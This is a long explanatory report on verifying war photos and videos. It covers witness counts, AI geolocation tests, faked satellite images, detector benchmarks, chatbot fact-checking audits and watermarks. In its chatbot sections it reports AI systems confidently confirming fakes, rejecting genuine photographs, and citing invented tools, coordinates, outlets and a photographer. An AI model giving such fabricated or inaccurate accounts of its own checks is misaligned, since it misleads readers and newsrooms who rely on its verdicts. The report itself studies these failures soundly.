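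A checker could have spotted that error within minutes using any photograph from the past few years, since the railway bridge looks the same every day. The Riyadh check needed a photograph taken after the missile struck, because an airliner's parking place changes by the hour. The comparison at Kerch rules out the video but does not establish what the drones did to the bridge, since one could have damaged the road surface somewhere the video does not show.

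Two days later the Houthis attacked Riyadh again and damaged the Public Investment Fund Tower, the tallest in the city. A user who posted a clip of the damaged tower asked X's chatbot whether it was genuine. Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026) ran a reverse image search and found no well-known news organisation carrying the clip, although Reuters, *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* had all covered the attack. An empty search is stronger evidence here than it would be for a ten-minute-old clip, because two days after such a widely covered attack, agencies would normally have bought or at least described the best footage.

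The attack was real in both Riyadh cases, so a fact-check that only labels the material fake can lead people to think the attack never happened. The Iranian embassy's AI picture of a blood-stained backpack illustrated a real strike on a school in Minab that killed children. Alimardani, an expert, told PolitiFact that people who deny the bombing now use the exposed fake to support their claim.

### Missing witnesses

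A large explosion in a busy place should produce many recordings within minutes. If only one exists, that is evidence that the explosion didn't happen, as Nick Waters argued about the Pentagon picture. The strength of that evidence depends on how many recordings a real explosion there would have produced.

Suppose that after a real event, people would post an average of n recordings an hour that a checker could find. If they post independently of each other, the chance of finding none after t hours is e^(−n × t), where e is about 2.718. There is also some chance, b, that nobody can post at all, for instance because the government has cut off the internet. The chance of silence after a real event is then

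b + (1 − b) × e^(−n × t)

The table applies this to a single picture when no independent recording of the event has appeared after half an hour. It starts from a 20% chance that the event is real and assumes that a fabricated event produces no independent recordings. All the inputs are invented.

| Place | n per hour | b | Chance of silence if the event is real | Chance left that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
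| City centre on a weekday | 20 | 1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Small town at half past midnight | 1 | 1% | 61% | 13% |
| Remote mountain road | 0.1 | 1% | 95% | 19% |
| City where the censor forbids filming | 20 | 50% | 50% | 11% |
| City during an internet shutdown | 20 | 90% | 90% | 18% |

Waiting longer helps in the small town and on the mountain road. It doesn't help in the three city rows, because the chance of silence has already fallen to its minimum, b. If there is a 50% chance that a censor is keeping witnesses quiet, even a week of silence can at most halve the odds that the event happened. Iran's government cut off most of the country's internet access for days in June 2025, and Israeli journalists need military approval to publish the exact sites of missile strikes. So during a war, the places with the most explosions can have the fewest public recordings.

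Many genuine recordings that contradict a clip are stronger evidence against it than a lack of other recordings, because checkers can compare the footage directly instead of guessing how many people would have filmed the event. When Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar on 23 June 2025, people in Doha heard loud bangs, and genuine videos showed flashes in the sky as air defences intercepted most of the missiles. Full Fact's *AI-generated video shared with claims it shows Iran attack on US airbase* found nothing in the genuine videos that resembled the dramatic explosions in a viral clip.

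Before counting recordings, a checker has to make sure they are independent. A hundred reposts of one clip count as one witness, and Wu and colleagues warn that several AI views made from the same reference images are hardly better. Geolocation helps to test for independence. Two genuine videos of one fire should come from two points that the checker can find on a map, and the smoke should drift in the same compass direction in both. Generators may learn to get this right too, but a forger would then need several views that agree with each other and accounts that look local.

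### AI models as geolocators

Many AI models can now name a likely location for a photograph within seconds. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes an August 2025 trial of their accuracy, which used holiday photographs taken by Bellingcat staff and scored each answer from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode did best. OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse than its predecessor, o4-mini-high, and in one case placed a city street in the wrong country, although the older model had named the street.

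One photograph showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models identified the country but not the town. Many of them answered Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, although that wheel stands on a pier. These models matched the most striking object in the photograph but not its surroundings. Two versions of GPT-5 placed the scene on a beach in France, and only AI Mode got the town right. Most of the 24 models invented something at some point, and even the best could give a wrong answer confidently.

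Larger tests give more reliable numbers, though mostly at a less detailed level. Talreja and colleagues compared AI models with three champion players on 500 scenes from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess locations from street-level images.

| Who guessed | Correct country |
|---|---|
| Three champion players | 90% to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 88% |
| Four small open-weight models | 58% to 69% |

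A checker usually needs the street, but the models become less accurate well before they get that specific. On another collection of images, The Decoder reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city 79% of the time and GPT-5 67%. GeoVista, an open model built for the task, scored 73% overall but only 45% on satellite images. Newer models have replaced most of these, so today's accuracy is probably higher.

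Talreja and colleagues also asked the models for their reasons and scored how well these matched an expert's, out of 100. The experts' reasons averaged 57 when compared with each other's, and the best models scored 42 to 44. A program that was given the location but not the picture, and made up plausible reasons, scored 18, and two of the small models did only a little better. Typical errors included inventing details, citing tools the model had not used, and treating features shared by several countries as unique to one. Models often settled on an answer first and justified it afterwards. A false reason can waste a checker's time, but if a model cites a bollard or sign that isn't in the picture, the checker can find that out by looking.

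In a 2025 test reported by Columbia Journalism Review, AI models identified locations more often than dates, and dates more often than photographers. When a model got the location wrong, it tended to get the rest wrong too.

Most people who use a chatbot to check a news picture already have a caption, but showing it to the chatbot can mislead it. Zhang and Wang gave five models photographs from 109 sites in 30 cities, with true but imprecise hints such as "I took this near X". The models repeated the hint almost as often when X was far away as when it was close. When a picture contained few clues, the typical error equalled the distance to X, which means the models were returning the hint. Someone checking a picture should therefore ask where it was taken without quoting the caption.

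Zhang and Wang also asked the models whether a photograph came from within 150 metres of a named place. They measured the answers with d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as a model gets better at telling true claims from false ones. No model reached 1. A model with a d′ of 1 and no leaning towards yes or no would accept 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones, so its "yes" would multiply the odds that a claim is true by about 2.2. When the models accepted a false claim, they gave a confidence of at least 0.8 in 84% of cases.

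An AI model is more useful for suggesting where an image or video was taken than for confirming it. A journalist can rule out a wrong suggestion in a few minutes with a map, but a newsroom that relies on a wrong confirmation could broadcast a fake.

### When the reference picture is false

All of these comparisons depend on a trustworthy picture of the real place, which is usually a satellite image when reporters cannot reach the site. In early March 2026, *Fake Image Of Destroyed Early Warning AN/FPS-132 Radar In Qatar* (Thompson, 2026) refuted a picture of a wrecked American radar by showing how little it resembled the installation in satellite images. Jake Godin of Bellingcat told NPR (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026) that satellite images had long been hard to fake because few organisations controlled them and a camera hundreds of miles up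 was difficult to imitate.

The *Tehran Times* posted a fake of this kind, a pair of "before" and "after" images that supposedly showed a radar destroyed in Qatar. The post had more than 950,000 views, according to DW. The "before" image was a genuine Google Earth capture from 10 February 2025, but it showed the US naval base in Manama, Bahrain. The "after" image was the same capture with damage added by AI.

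Several details showed that the "after" image was fake. AFP's report, carried by Channels TV, noted a row of cars parked in identical positions in both images. If each of ten parking spaces is equally likely to be full or empty, images from two unrelated moments would show the same pattern about once in a thousand times (1 in 2^10). AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* also noted extra buildings found only in the "after" image, which a missile strike could not explain.

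Both bases had come under attack. Al Jazeera reported that two ballistic missiles had hit the base in Qatar, and NPR notes that genuine satellite images later showed damage in Bahrain, though not the damage in the fake. Those images came too late for the first week's arguments. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, citing *The Economist*, reports that Planet Labs, the largest commercial operator of imaging satellites, was holding back high-resolution pictures of the Middle East for two weeks, which left checkers with nothing recent to compare a fake with. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) says that the company had blocked the pictures at the request of the Trump administration.

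On 30 July 2026 Google made such fakes much easier to produce. Horowitz (2026), in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, announced a "create image" button on the web version of Google Earth. A user could zoom in on a place, describe a scene, and get a picture built on Google's satellite, aerial and 3D data. Horowitz suggested using it to show pupils Pompeii before the eruption, or to show clients a shopping district on an empty lot.

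Testers quickly used the tool to make other fake images. AFP generated an explosion in Paris, a bomb crater in Russia and an Islamic State training ground in Syria (*‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash*, The Straits Times, 2026). NPR made an image of Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, on fire. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists added a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies war footage, said that people were already inventing military positions and relabelling buildings as schools. The investigator Henk van Ess told NPR that if Google kept developing the tool, people would produce fakes in the same program that others rely on to expose them. Google withdrew the tool on 31 July.

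Google said in its defence that the generated pictures carried a watermark and never appeared in the main Google Earth for others to see, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). The second point is correct, so Google Earth could still be used as a reference. The danger came from screenshots. Anyone who receives a satellite image as a screenshot can ask for the coordinates and date, then open the place in Google Earth. If the sender can't provide them, the image is very weak evidence. Withdrawing the button made such fakes less convenient to produce, but anyone with a screenshot and an image generator can still make them, as the *Tehran Times* fake did about five months before the button existed.

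Official maps and commercial images were sometimes false before AI. The Federation of American Scientists has documented that Israel's official map replaces some military sites with fake farms and desert, and that a company sold the federation a doctored image of a Dutch air base. In 2018 the federation found that Yandex, a Russian mapping service, had revealed the exact locations of more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey by blurring them. AI could hide a site without leaving an obvious blur. The federation worries that governments could ask mapping companies to make a new missile silo look like an ordinary field.

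The best protection against a faked or censored satellite image is a second image from a provider in another country, since a forger or censor would have to influence both providers. The European Union publishes free images from its Sentinel-2 satellites, which photograph most land about every five days, clouds permitting. Each pixel is ten metres wide, so a 30-metre radar dome is three pixels across. That may be enough to show whether the dome has gone, but not whether the cars beside it have moved.

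## Detectors, chatbots and the human eye

Matching a clip to a map takes patience and a reference picture, so many people first try something that gives an answer in seconds, such as software that scores the file, a chatbot, or their own eyes. All three can help, but each is nearly worthless under some conditions.

### How a detector scores a file

Most detectors are neural networks. Their developers collect large numbers of real and synthetic pictures, label each one, and adjust the network until it separates the two groups. To judge a new picture, the program resizes or crops it, turns it into a list of numbers called features, and adds these up using weights fixed in training. A standard formula converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

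score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. The program flags the picture if the score passes a threshold, often 0.5. Video detectors score a sample of frames, sometimes only eight, and some also measure how the picture changes from frame to frame. Watermark readers instead look for a signal that the generator was designed to add to the file.

The developers don't tell the network what to look for. Ideally it picks up faint regularities that a generator leaves when it turns its compressed version of a picture into pixels. But any difference between the real and synthetic pictures can help it in training, so if most of the synthetic ones happen to be square, it may learn to flag square pictures.

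The useful traces are also fragile. Bellingcat's *Testing AI or Not* (2023) cites Kevin Guo, the founder of the detection company Hive, as saying that resizing or distorting a picture alters its pixels and destroys these traces. That may be why Hive's tool gave two nearly identical copies of the Pentagon picture such different scores.

### How researchers measure detectors

The detection rate is the share of synthetic items that a detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of real items that it wrongly flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of real items that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. A detector that flags everything, flags nothing or guesses at random has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

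The AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic item scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Here too, 50% is what guessing would give, and a figure below 50% means that real items tend to score higher.

Suppose three synthetic clips score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two real clips score 0.55 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags two of the three synthetic clips and one of the two real ones, so its balanced accuracy is (67% + 50%) / 2, or 58%. The synthetic clip scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a synthetic and a real clip, so the AUC is 83%. Raising the threshold to 0.58 removes the false alarm and lifts the balanced accuracy to 83%, while the AUC stays the same. A detector with a high AUC can therefore misclassify many clips if its threshold doesn't suit the material.

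### How often a flag is right

None of these measures gives the probability that a flagged clip is synthetic, which also depends on how common synthetic clips are. If 100 of 1,000 clips are synthetic, a detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% flags 80 of the synthetic clips and 90 of the 900 real ones. Only 80 of its 170 flags, or 47%, are right.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. A flag is 80/10 = 8 times likelier on a synthetic clip than on a real one, and the starting odds are 1 to 9:

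1/9 × 8 = 8/9

Odds of 8 to 9 are a probability of 47%. The next table applies the same detector to 1,000 clips from other mixtures.

| Share of clips that are synthetic | Synthetic clips flagged | Real clips flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

A platform that scans every upload is probably nearer the top of the table, while a fact-checker who examines a clip because its skyline looks wrong is nearer the bottom. The same tool can therefore be a bad filter for the platform but a useful second opinion for the fact-checker.

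Many tools present their score as a percentage. A score of "90% likely AI" means, at best, that nine out of ten files with that score are synthetic in the mixture on which the developers tuned the tool, but readers tend to apply that rate to any file. If half of the tuning files were synthetic, a score of 90% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. In a feed where one clip in ten is synthetic, the odds that a clip with this score is synthetic are 1/9 × 9 = 1, so it is as likely to be real as fake.

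### Detectors on crisis video

These calculations assume that a detector performs as well on news footage as it did in its developers' tests. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) checks that assumption with RA-Bench, a set of 17,886 clips of wars, disasters, accidents and other crises. The researchers took 1,830 short clips from 675 public videos. They gave the first frame of each clip, with a written description, to as many as nine video generators, which continued the scene and produced the other 16,056 clips. A forger would animate a real photograph of a street or an airport in the same way. The researchers saved every clip in the same video format and removed the sound, so that a detector couldn't use those details to tell real clips from synthetic ones.

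Seven conventional detectors had achieved AUCs of 67.6% to 98.6% on public reference sets. On RA-Bench, their average AUC ranged from 43.9% to 57.3%, depending on the generator. In 26 of the 63 combinations of detector and generator, the real clips tended to get the higher "fake" scores. When Liang and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the real clips, the detectors caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the synthetic clips, depending on the generator. Flagging 5% of all clips at random would have worked about as well.

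The comparison with the reference sets is only a rough one, because those sets contained different clips. CNNSpot, one of the seven detectors, dates from 2020, long before the generators in the test, but newer detectors' scores also fell sharply. ReStraV, from 2025, fell from 98.6% to an average of 58.1% on the four open generators, whose weights anyone can download, and 54.9% on the five closed ones, which run only on their makers' computers.

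Choosing the detector with the best record did not help much. Among the six detectors with a shared reference set, UnivFD dropped from second place to sixth on RA-Bench, and no detector came first on every generator. To pick the right detector for a clip, a checker needs to know which generator made it, and that is usually unknown.

Other detectors adapt multimodal models, the kind of AI behind chatbots that accept pictures, to spot synthetic video. One of these, a version of a program called Skyra, seems to judge clips partly by their length. It detected 33.8% of clips from the generator Wan2.2, but 96.4% when the researchers made all the clips about five seconds long and changed nothing else. Skyra receives a time label with every frame. In a dataset released for such detectors, clips that ended at exactly five seconds were more often of one type, so the program probably learned to treat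 length as a clue. Replacing the time labels with frame numbers cut its average balanced accuracy from 68.5% to 54.4%, although the pictures were identical.

General-purpose models used without adaptation did not solve the problem either. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of those tested, with a balanced accuracy of about 63%. GPT-5.5 labelled almost every clip as real, so it accepted more than 99% of the real clips but caught only 2.9% to 4.4% of the synthetic ones.

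### What people recognise

Liang and colleagues showed the same clips to 20 university students, who could replay each one and had to label it "real", "uncertain" or "generated". Three students judged each clip without knowing its source.

| Clips | Judged generated | Judged real |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 22.8% | 71.9% |
| From open generators | 68.6% | 26.3% |
| From closed generators | 52.9% | 40.6% |
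| From Seedance 2.0, the hardest closed generator | 40.7% | 51.9% |

The students detected 60.3% of all the synthetic clips and wrongly flagged 22.8% of the real ones, so a verdict of "generated" has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. For clips from Seedance 2.0 the ratio is 1.8. If half the clips came from that generator and the rest were real, a student who called one fake would be right about 64% of the time.

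Individual students varied widely. One recognised 18.8% of the synthetic clips and another 87.5%, and the most suspicious student accepted only 13.7% of the real clips as real. The students saw the clips without captions, replies or user names, which can help or mislead viewers in real life.

*We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, a December 2025 paper about still pictures, notes that people in earlier studies did only slightly better than random guessing. It suggests that people overestimate their skill because they remember the fakes they caught but often don't notice the ones that fooled them. Pal (2026), in *What happens when AI detectors fail?*, cites research in which structured training improved people's recognition of AI-made faces. This skill may be of little use for judging a picture of a burning refinery.

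People are better at spotting fakes when they have real images to compare them with. PolitiFact rejected a video of the supposedly sunken USS Abraham Lincoln partly because the lines on the ship did not match those in photographs of the real carrier.

#### The clips that fooled every reviewer

All three students had labelled 1,080 of the synthetic clips as real. Two more reviewers then judged these clips, again without knowing the source, and both accepted 633 of them. Those 633 clips, about 4% of the synthetic ones, had fooled all five people. Some of that was luck. For 41% of the 1,080 clips, at least one of the new reviewers was not fooled, so a sixth reviewer would probably catch some of the 633 as well.

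A forger doesn't need a high average, because he can make many clips and post the best. Seedance 2.0 produced 159 of the 633 clips from 1,522 attempts, or 10.4%. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten clips is this convincing is

1 − 0.896^10 ≈ 67%

The forger also has to recognise which clip it is, but that is not hard when he can show them to friends.

Detectors give little protection against such clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 34.3% of the 633 clips, against 49.9% of a comparable mixture from the same generators. The seven conventional detectors averaged an AUC of 47.5%, only slightly worse than before, because they had already been near chance. If a viewer finds a clip convincing, a reassuring result from Gemini is weaker evidence than an independent second opinion would be, because Gemini and human viewers tend to fail on the same clips.

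### What sharing does to a clip

Most people who see a synthetic video see a copy that someone has downloaded, shrunk, uploaded to another platform and perhaps added a logo to. Liang and colleagues simulated this with 150 real clips and the 1,350 synthetic clips made from them. They treated real and synthetic clips identically, compressing each one twice, halving its width and height, reducing it to eight frames a second, and putting a small invented news badge in the upper right corner.

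The table gives average results for five configurations of the adapted multimodal detectors. The false alarm rates are calculated from the reported balanced accuracy and detection rate.

| Version of the clips | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% | 27% | 1.7 |
| Compressed twice | 29.9% | 21% | 1.4 |
| Compressed, eight frames a second | 19.8% | 24% | 0.8 |
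| Compressed, with news badge | 14.0% | 12% | 1.2 |
| Compressed, half the width and height | 7.9% | 15% | 0.5 |
| All of these | 1.4% | 7% | 0.2 |

By the last row, the detectors had nearly stopped flagging clips, and they flagged real ones about five times as often as synthetic ones. A checker can't simply reverse their verdicts, because checkers seldom know what has been done to a clip. The conventional detectors' average AUC fell from 51.4%, already close to guessing, to 47.3%.

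Adding the badge to the compressed clips halved the detection rate, and the detectors also accepted more of the real clips. This is the strangest result, because the badge left the rest of the scene unchanged. A forger can add a badge in a minute, and misleading clips often carry one anyway, since accounts that copy the look of news channels put badges on whatever they post.

The simulation is harsh, since not every shared clip goes through all four steps, and real platforms process video in their own ways. Still, double compression alone cut the detection rate by a third. Before using a detector, a checker should look for the earliest and largest copy of the file, which the search for older copies may already have found.

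### Pictures that had already circulated

Still pictures give detectors less to work with than video but also go through fewer steps. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 24 detectors and multimodal models on 600 AI-made or AI-edited pictures that people had shared and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The fakes came from news reports, fact-checks and social media. A person checked the evidence for every label. The last column of the table assumes that one picture in ten is synthetic.

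| Type of program | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten conventional detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 2.4 | 21% |
| Six multimodal models adapted for detection | 38.7% | 17.8% | 2.2 | 19% |
| Eight general-purpose multimodal models | 51.9% | 5.6% | 9.3 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the eight | 60.0% | 1.6% | 38 | 81% |

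All ten conventional detectors scored lower than they had averaged on eight earlier test sets. The detector with the best earlier record fell from 95.0% balanced accuracy to 60.6%. One reason is that many of the fakes are small edits. Twenty of them have a known original photograph, and in 17 of those pairs most of the programs accepted both versions as real. In one case from China, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 programs both flagged the edited picture and accepted the original.

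The general-purpose models did much better, but partly because they used information outside the picture. Of the 600 fakes, 126 came from posts with surrounding text or other material, and the researchers also tested these cropped to the picture alone. Cropping raised the conventional detectors' average detection rate by 5 points and lowered the general-purpose models' by 12.8. The largest drop, 44.8 points, came on 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and the text of the claim. GPT-5.6 rejected a video still of a train when the watermark of OpenAI's video generator Sora was visible, but accepted it as plausible news footage after the watermark was cropped out.

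Recalled facts also helped. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, rejected the picture of the burning Hollywood sign partly because the sign had survived the 2025 wildfires, while GPT-5.6 accepted it because the light and terrain looked right for a real fire. A person could have rejected the picture for the same good reason as Kimi, but only because journalists had already reported that the sign was standing. Yu and colleagues warn that earlier exposure to the pictures may have influenced the models, since fact-checkers had written about many of them. The models would therefore probably do worse than 81% on pictures posted only ten minutes ago.

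Running many programs does not remove the problem, because they tend to miss the same pictures. For 222 of the 600 fakes (37%), at least three quarters of the 24 programs accepted the picture as real. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened for only about 12% of the fakes. Combining different types of program sometimes helped. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 45 of the 94 fakes that every conventional detector missed. But flagging every picture that either program flags also combines their false alarms.

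### Commercial tools in the newsroom

Neither test covers the tools that journalists mostly use, which are commercial services such as Hive and Sightengine. The user uploads a file and gets a percentage within seconds. The companies update their models, so they may do better than research detectors from a few years ago. But the models aren't published, so outsiders can only test them by uploading files and checking the results.

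The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes tests of more than a dozen online tools. Many detected some AI material well, but none was accurate enough to trust completely. The newspaper concluded that the tools can help to confirm a suspicion, but that other research should support any verdict. This fits the base-rate table, which shows that a flag is much stronger evidence when there is already reason to doubt the file.

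False alarms are especially damaging in a war, because anyone who wants to deny a real attack can cite them. In late April and early May 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran 15 authentic photographs of the war in Iran through Hive, Sightengine, AI or Not, ZeroGPT and ScamAI. The tools wrongly labelled the photographs AI-generated in 10 of 75 verdicts (13.33%). ScamAI made six of those errors, and the other four tools made four errors in 60 verdicts, or about 7%.

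Fifteen photographs are too few to rank the tools. Even a tool that made no errors could have a false alarm rate as high as 18%, since a tool with that rate would still classify all 15 correctly about one time in twenty. The test included no synthetic pictures, so it did not measure detection rates, and a tool that called everything real would have had a perfect result.

Because the tools can label real material as fake and fake material as real, fact-checkers look for other evidence. If Lead Stories had relied on its five detection tools, it would have accepted the Riyadh airport clip as real. A photograph of the wreck showed that the clip was fake.

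### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

Since March 2025, anyone on X has been able to tag Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, under a post and ask whether it is true. During the first days of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, Grok published about 130,000 posts on the conflict. Nearly half of them dealt with misinformation and verification, according to the Digital Forensic Research Lab's study *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025).

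One AI-generated video of a ruined airport in Tel Aviv had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. Until a Community Note appeared, Grok wrongly confirmed in 31% of its replies that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. In other replies it placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and it sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also cited text reading "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but the only text in the video was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

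Because the replies vary, a user can keep asking until they get the answer they want. If each reply has a 31% chance of confirming the video and the replies are independent, someone who asks three times has a 67% chance of getting at least one confirmation, which they can post as a screenshot.

ASL19, which runs the Persian-language fact-checking site Factnameh, found similar failures nine months later, when the new war began. According to its *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026), Grok got times and places wrong, confused real footage with AI-generated material, and gave different answers depending on the language of the question. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Grok had placed a real video from Tehran in Italy because of the "Italian tricolor flags" along the road; Iran's flag has the same three colours.

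Other chatbots have made both kinds of error. For the NewsGuard report *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) made 20 videos with Sora to illustrate false claims, then asked Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated. They counted a refusal to answer as a failure.

| Chatbot | Failures with Sora's visible watermark | Failures after its removal |
|---|---|---|
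| Grok | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% |

OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but the chatbot's answers mentioned this in only 2.5% of the tests. In one test, Grok attributed a watermarked clip to "Sora News", an outlet that doesn't exist. In November 2025, AFP found that Google's Gemini had generated a picture of a protest that both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot called genuine (RNZ, 2025).

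Chomnalez and Marchl used no real videos, so their test did not measure how often the chatbots reject genuine footage. In August 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported a test in which the Tow Center at Columbia University showed seven chatbots ten genuine photographs by news photographers. Every chatbot called at least one photograph AI-generated, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did so for six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza because it had found no copy at any news agency. That reasoning is sensible if the search is good, but this search had missed Reuters. Only 14 of the 280 answers gave the correct location, date and credit for a photograph. Copilot once wrote a complete report of its checks, citing invented tools and coordinates, and attributed an earthquake photograph from Myanmar to a "John Smith" in Moscow.

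Full Fact began a longer trial in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini a neutral question about the claim. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. Grok identified an AI picture of burning ambulances as a real scene from an arson attack in London, and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

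The companies objected to the method. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used a developer connection instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts instead of the pictures. Google said that the Gemini versions were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. The objections have some merit, but Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, by which time the fact-checks were probably online.

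#### Where the right answers come from

Timing explains much of the difference between these audits and the good results on *WildAIGC-Bench*. In the airport case, DFRLab found a Community Note under the video at 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it at 2:40. Grok's replies improved, and it cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although some replies still called the footage real. After Full Fact published its articles, it saw several chatbots give correct answers, often citing the articles, while others repeated the error.

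According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), Grok's mentions of Factnameh rose from three on 27 February 2026 to 147 the next day, when the war began. By 8 April there had been 560, in 17 languages. A user who asks Grok about a week-old picture may therefore be getting a fact-checker's work secondhand, with some risk that the chatbot distorts it. In the first hour there may be no fact-check to find, and a confident answer then rests on how the picture looks and on news reports about something similar. DFRLab gives an example involving another AI video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok cited accurate CNN and CBS News reports of Iranian strikes and wrongly treated them as support for the clip.

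If a chatbot such as Grok links to a fact-check, the reader can open it and see whether it concerns the same picture. A verdict without a source deserves about as much trust as a stranger's impression. Asking a second chatbot adds little, since both may draw on the same pages.

### What a conversation with an AI teaches

A chatbot that gives correct answers may still leave its users no better at judging new pictures on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people for a month. In each session, participants saw news headlines with pictures, half real and half fabricated, and rated each as real or fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which searched the web for evidence and tried to persuade anyone who had judged wrongly. Afterwards they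 judged new items alone.

Talking with the chatbot raised accuracy on the items discussed by 21% on average. But when people judged new items alone straight after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because they recognised fewer of the fakes. Their unassisted accuracy before each session's conversations did not change significantly, so the month of practice brought no measurable improvement. The drop may reflect people relying on the chatbot and then having to do without it, more than a lasting loss of skill.

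The study was small, and each person judged only four new items after a session. The researchers had also removed the 6 of 55 items that their chatbot got wrong, so participants discussed only items it had already judged correctly. Outside the laboratory, a persuasive chatbot would sometimes argue for the wrong answer, and the 21% gain would shrink.

The chatbot gave participants the evidence, so they never had to find any themselves. They might learn more from a chatbot that asked them to look for an older copy of the picture or name the fire service responsible, but Rani and colleagues did not test this.

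## Watermarks, provenance records and labelling laws

Detectors estimate a picture's origin from traces that sharing tends to destroy. The company behind an image generator can add a watermark, a signal that a matching tool can later recognise. It can also attach a provenance record, signed information about how the file was made and edited. Both can provide much stronger evidence about a file than a detector can, but only if the company takes part, and neither shows whether the pictured event happened.

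### Hiding a signal and reading it back

SynthID is an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. Its engineers trained two neural networks together. One changes a picture's pixels too slightly for people to notice, and the other learns to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. During training, a program crops, compresses or recolours the marked picture before passing it to the second network, so the first learns to make changes that survive such edits. Google's servers add the mark before the user receives a picture, and they mark every frame of a video. *SynthID-Image* (2025), by Sven Gowal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reported that the system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

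The reader can't look for an exact copy of the signal, because a shared picture has often lost part of it. Instead, it measures whether the picture agrees with the signal more closely than chance would allow. *The Stable Signature* (2023), by Pierre Fernandez and colleagues at Meta and the French institute Inria, describes a different watermark that is easier to work through. It hides 48 bits, each a 0 or a 1, in every picture a generator makes. The reader extracts 48 bits from any picture and counts how many match. In an unmarked picture, each bit matches with a probability of one half. If the reader requires at least 41 matches, the chance of a false alarm is

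[C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2^48 ≈ 0.0000003

where C(48,k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 48. That is about one unmarked picture in three million.

Damage to a watermarked picture flips some of the watermark's bits. If each bit still has a 90% chance of being right, the watermark reader finds the mark in 90% of pictures, but if that chance drops to 80%, it finds the mark in only 23%. The false alarm rate hardly changes, because cropping or compressing an unmarked picture doesn't make it resemble a secret signal. Detectors that don't rely on a watermark lack this protection, so the same damage can change their false alarm rate.

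When Fernandez and colleagues cropped watermarked pictures to 10% of their original area, their detector still recognised more than 90% of them, with a false alarm rate below one in a million. Gowal and colleagues found that SynthID-O, a variant Google offers to partners, also stood up well to common changes. Both groups were testing systems they had developed, and their results don't show how often marks survive several rounds of sharing on social media.

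People can also remove marks deliberately. Academic researchers have stripped invisible watermarks from test images without visibly damaging the images, and have transferred marks to pictures that never had them. A forger can avoid a watermark more easily by choosing a generator that doesn't add one.

### Other companies adopt SynthID

On 19 May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that images made with ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or OpenAI's developer interface would carry SynthID. It had been attaching provenance records to its images since 2024, and it added SynthID to audio on 31 July 2026. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues note that Google has a similar partnership with the chip maker Nvidia.

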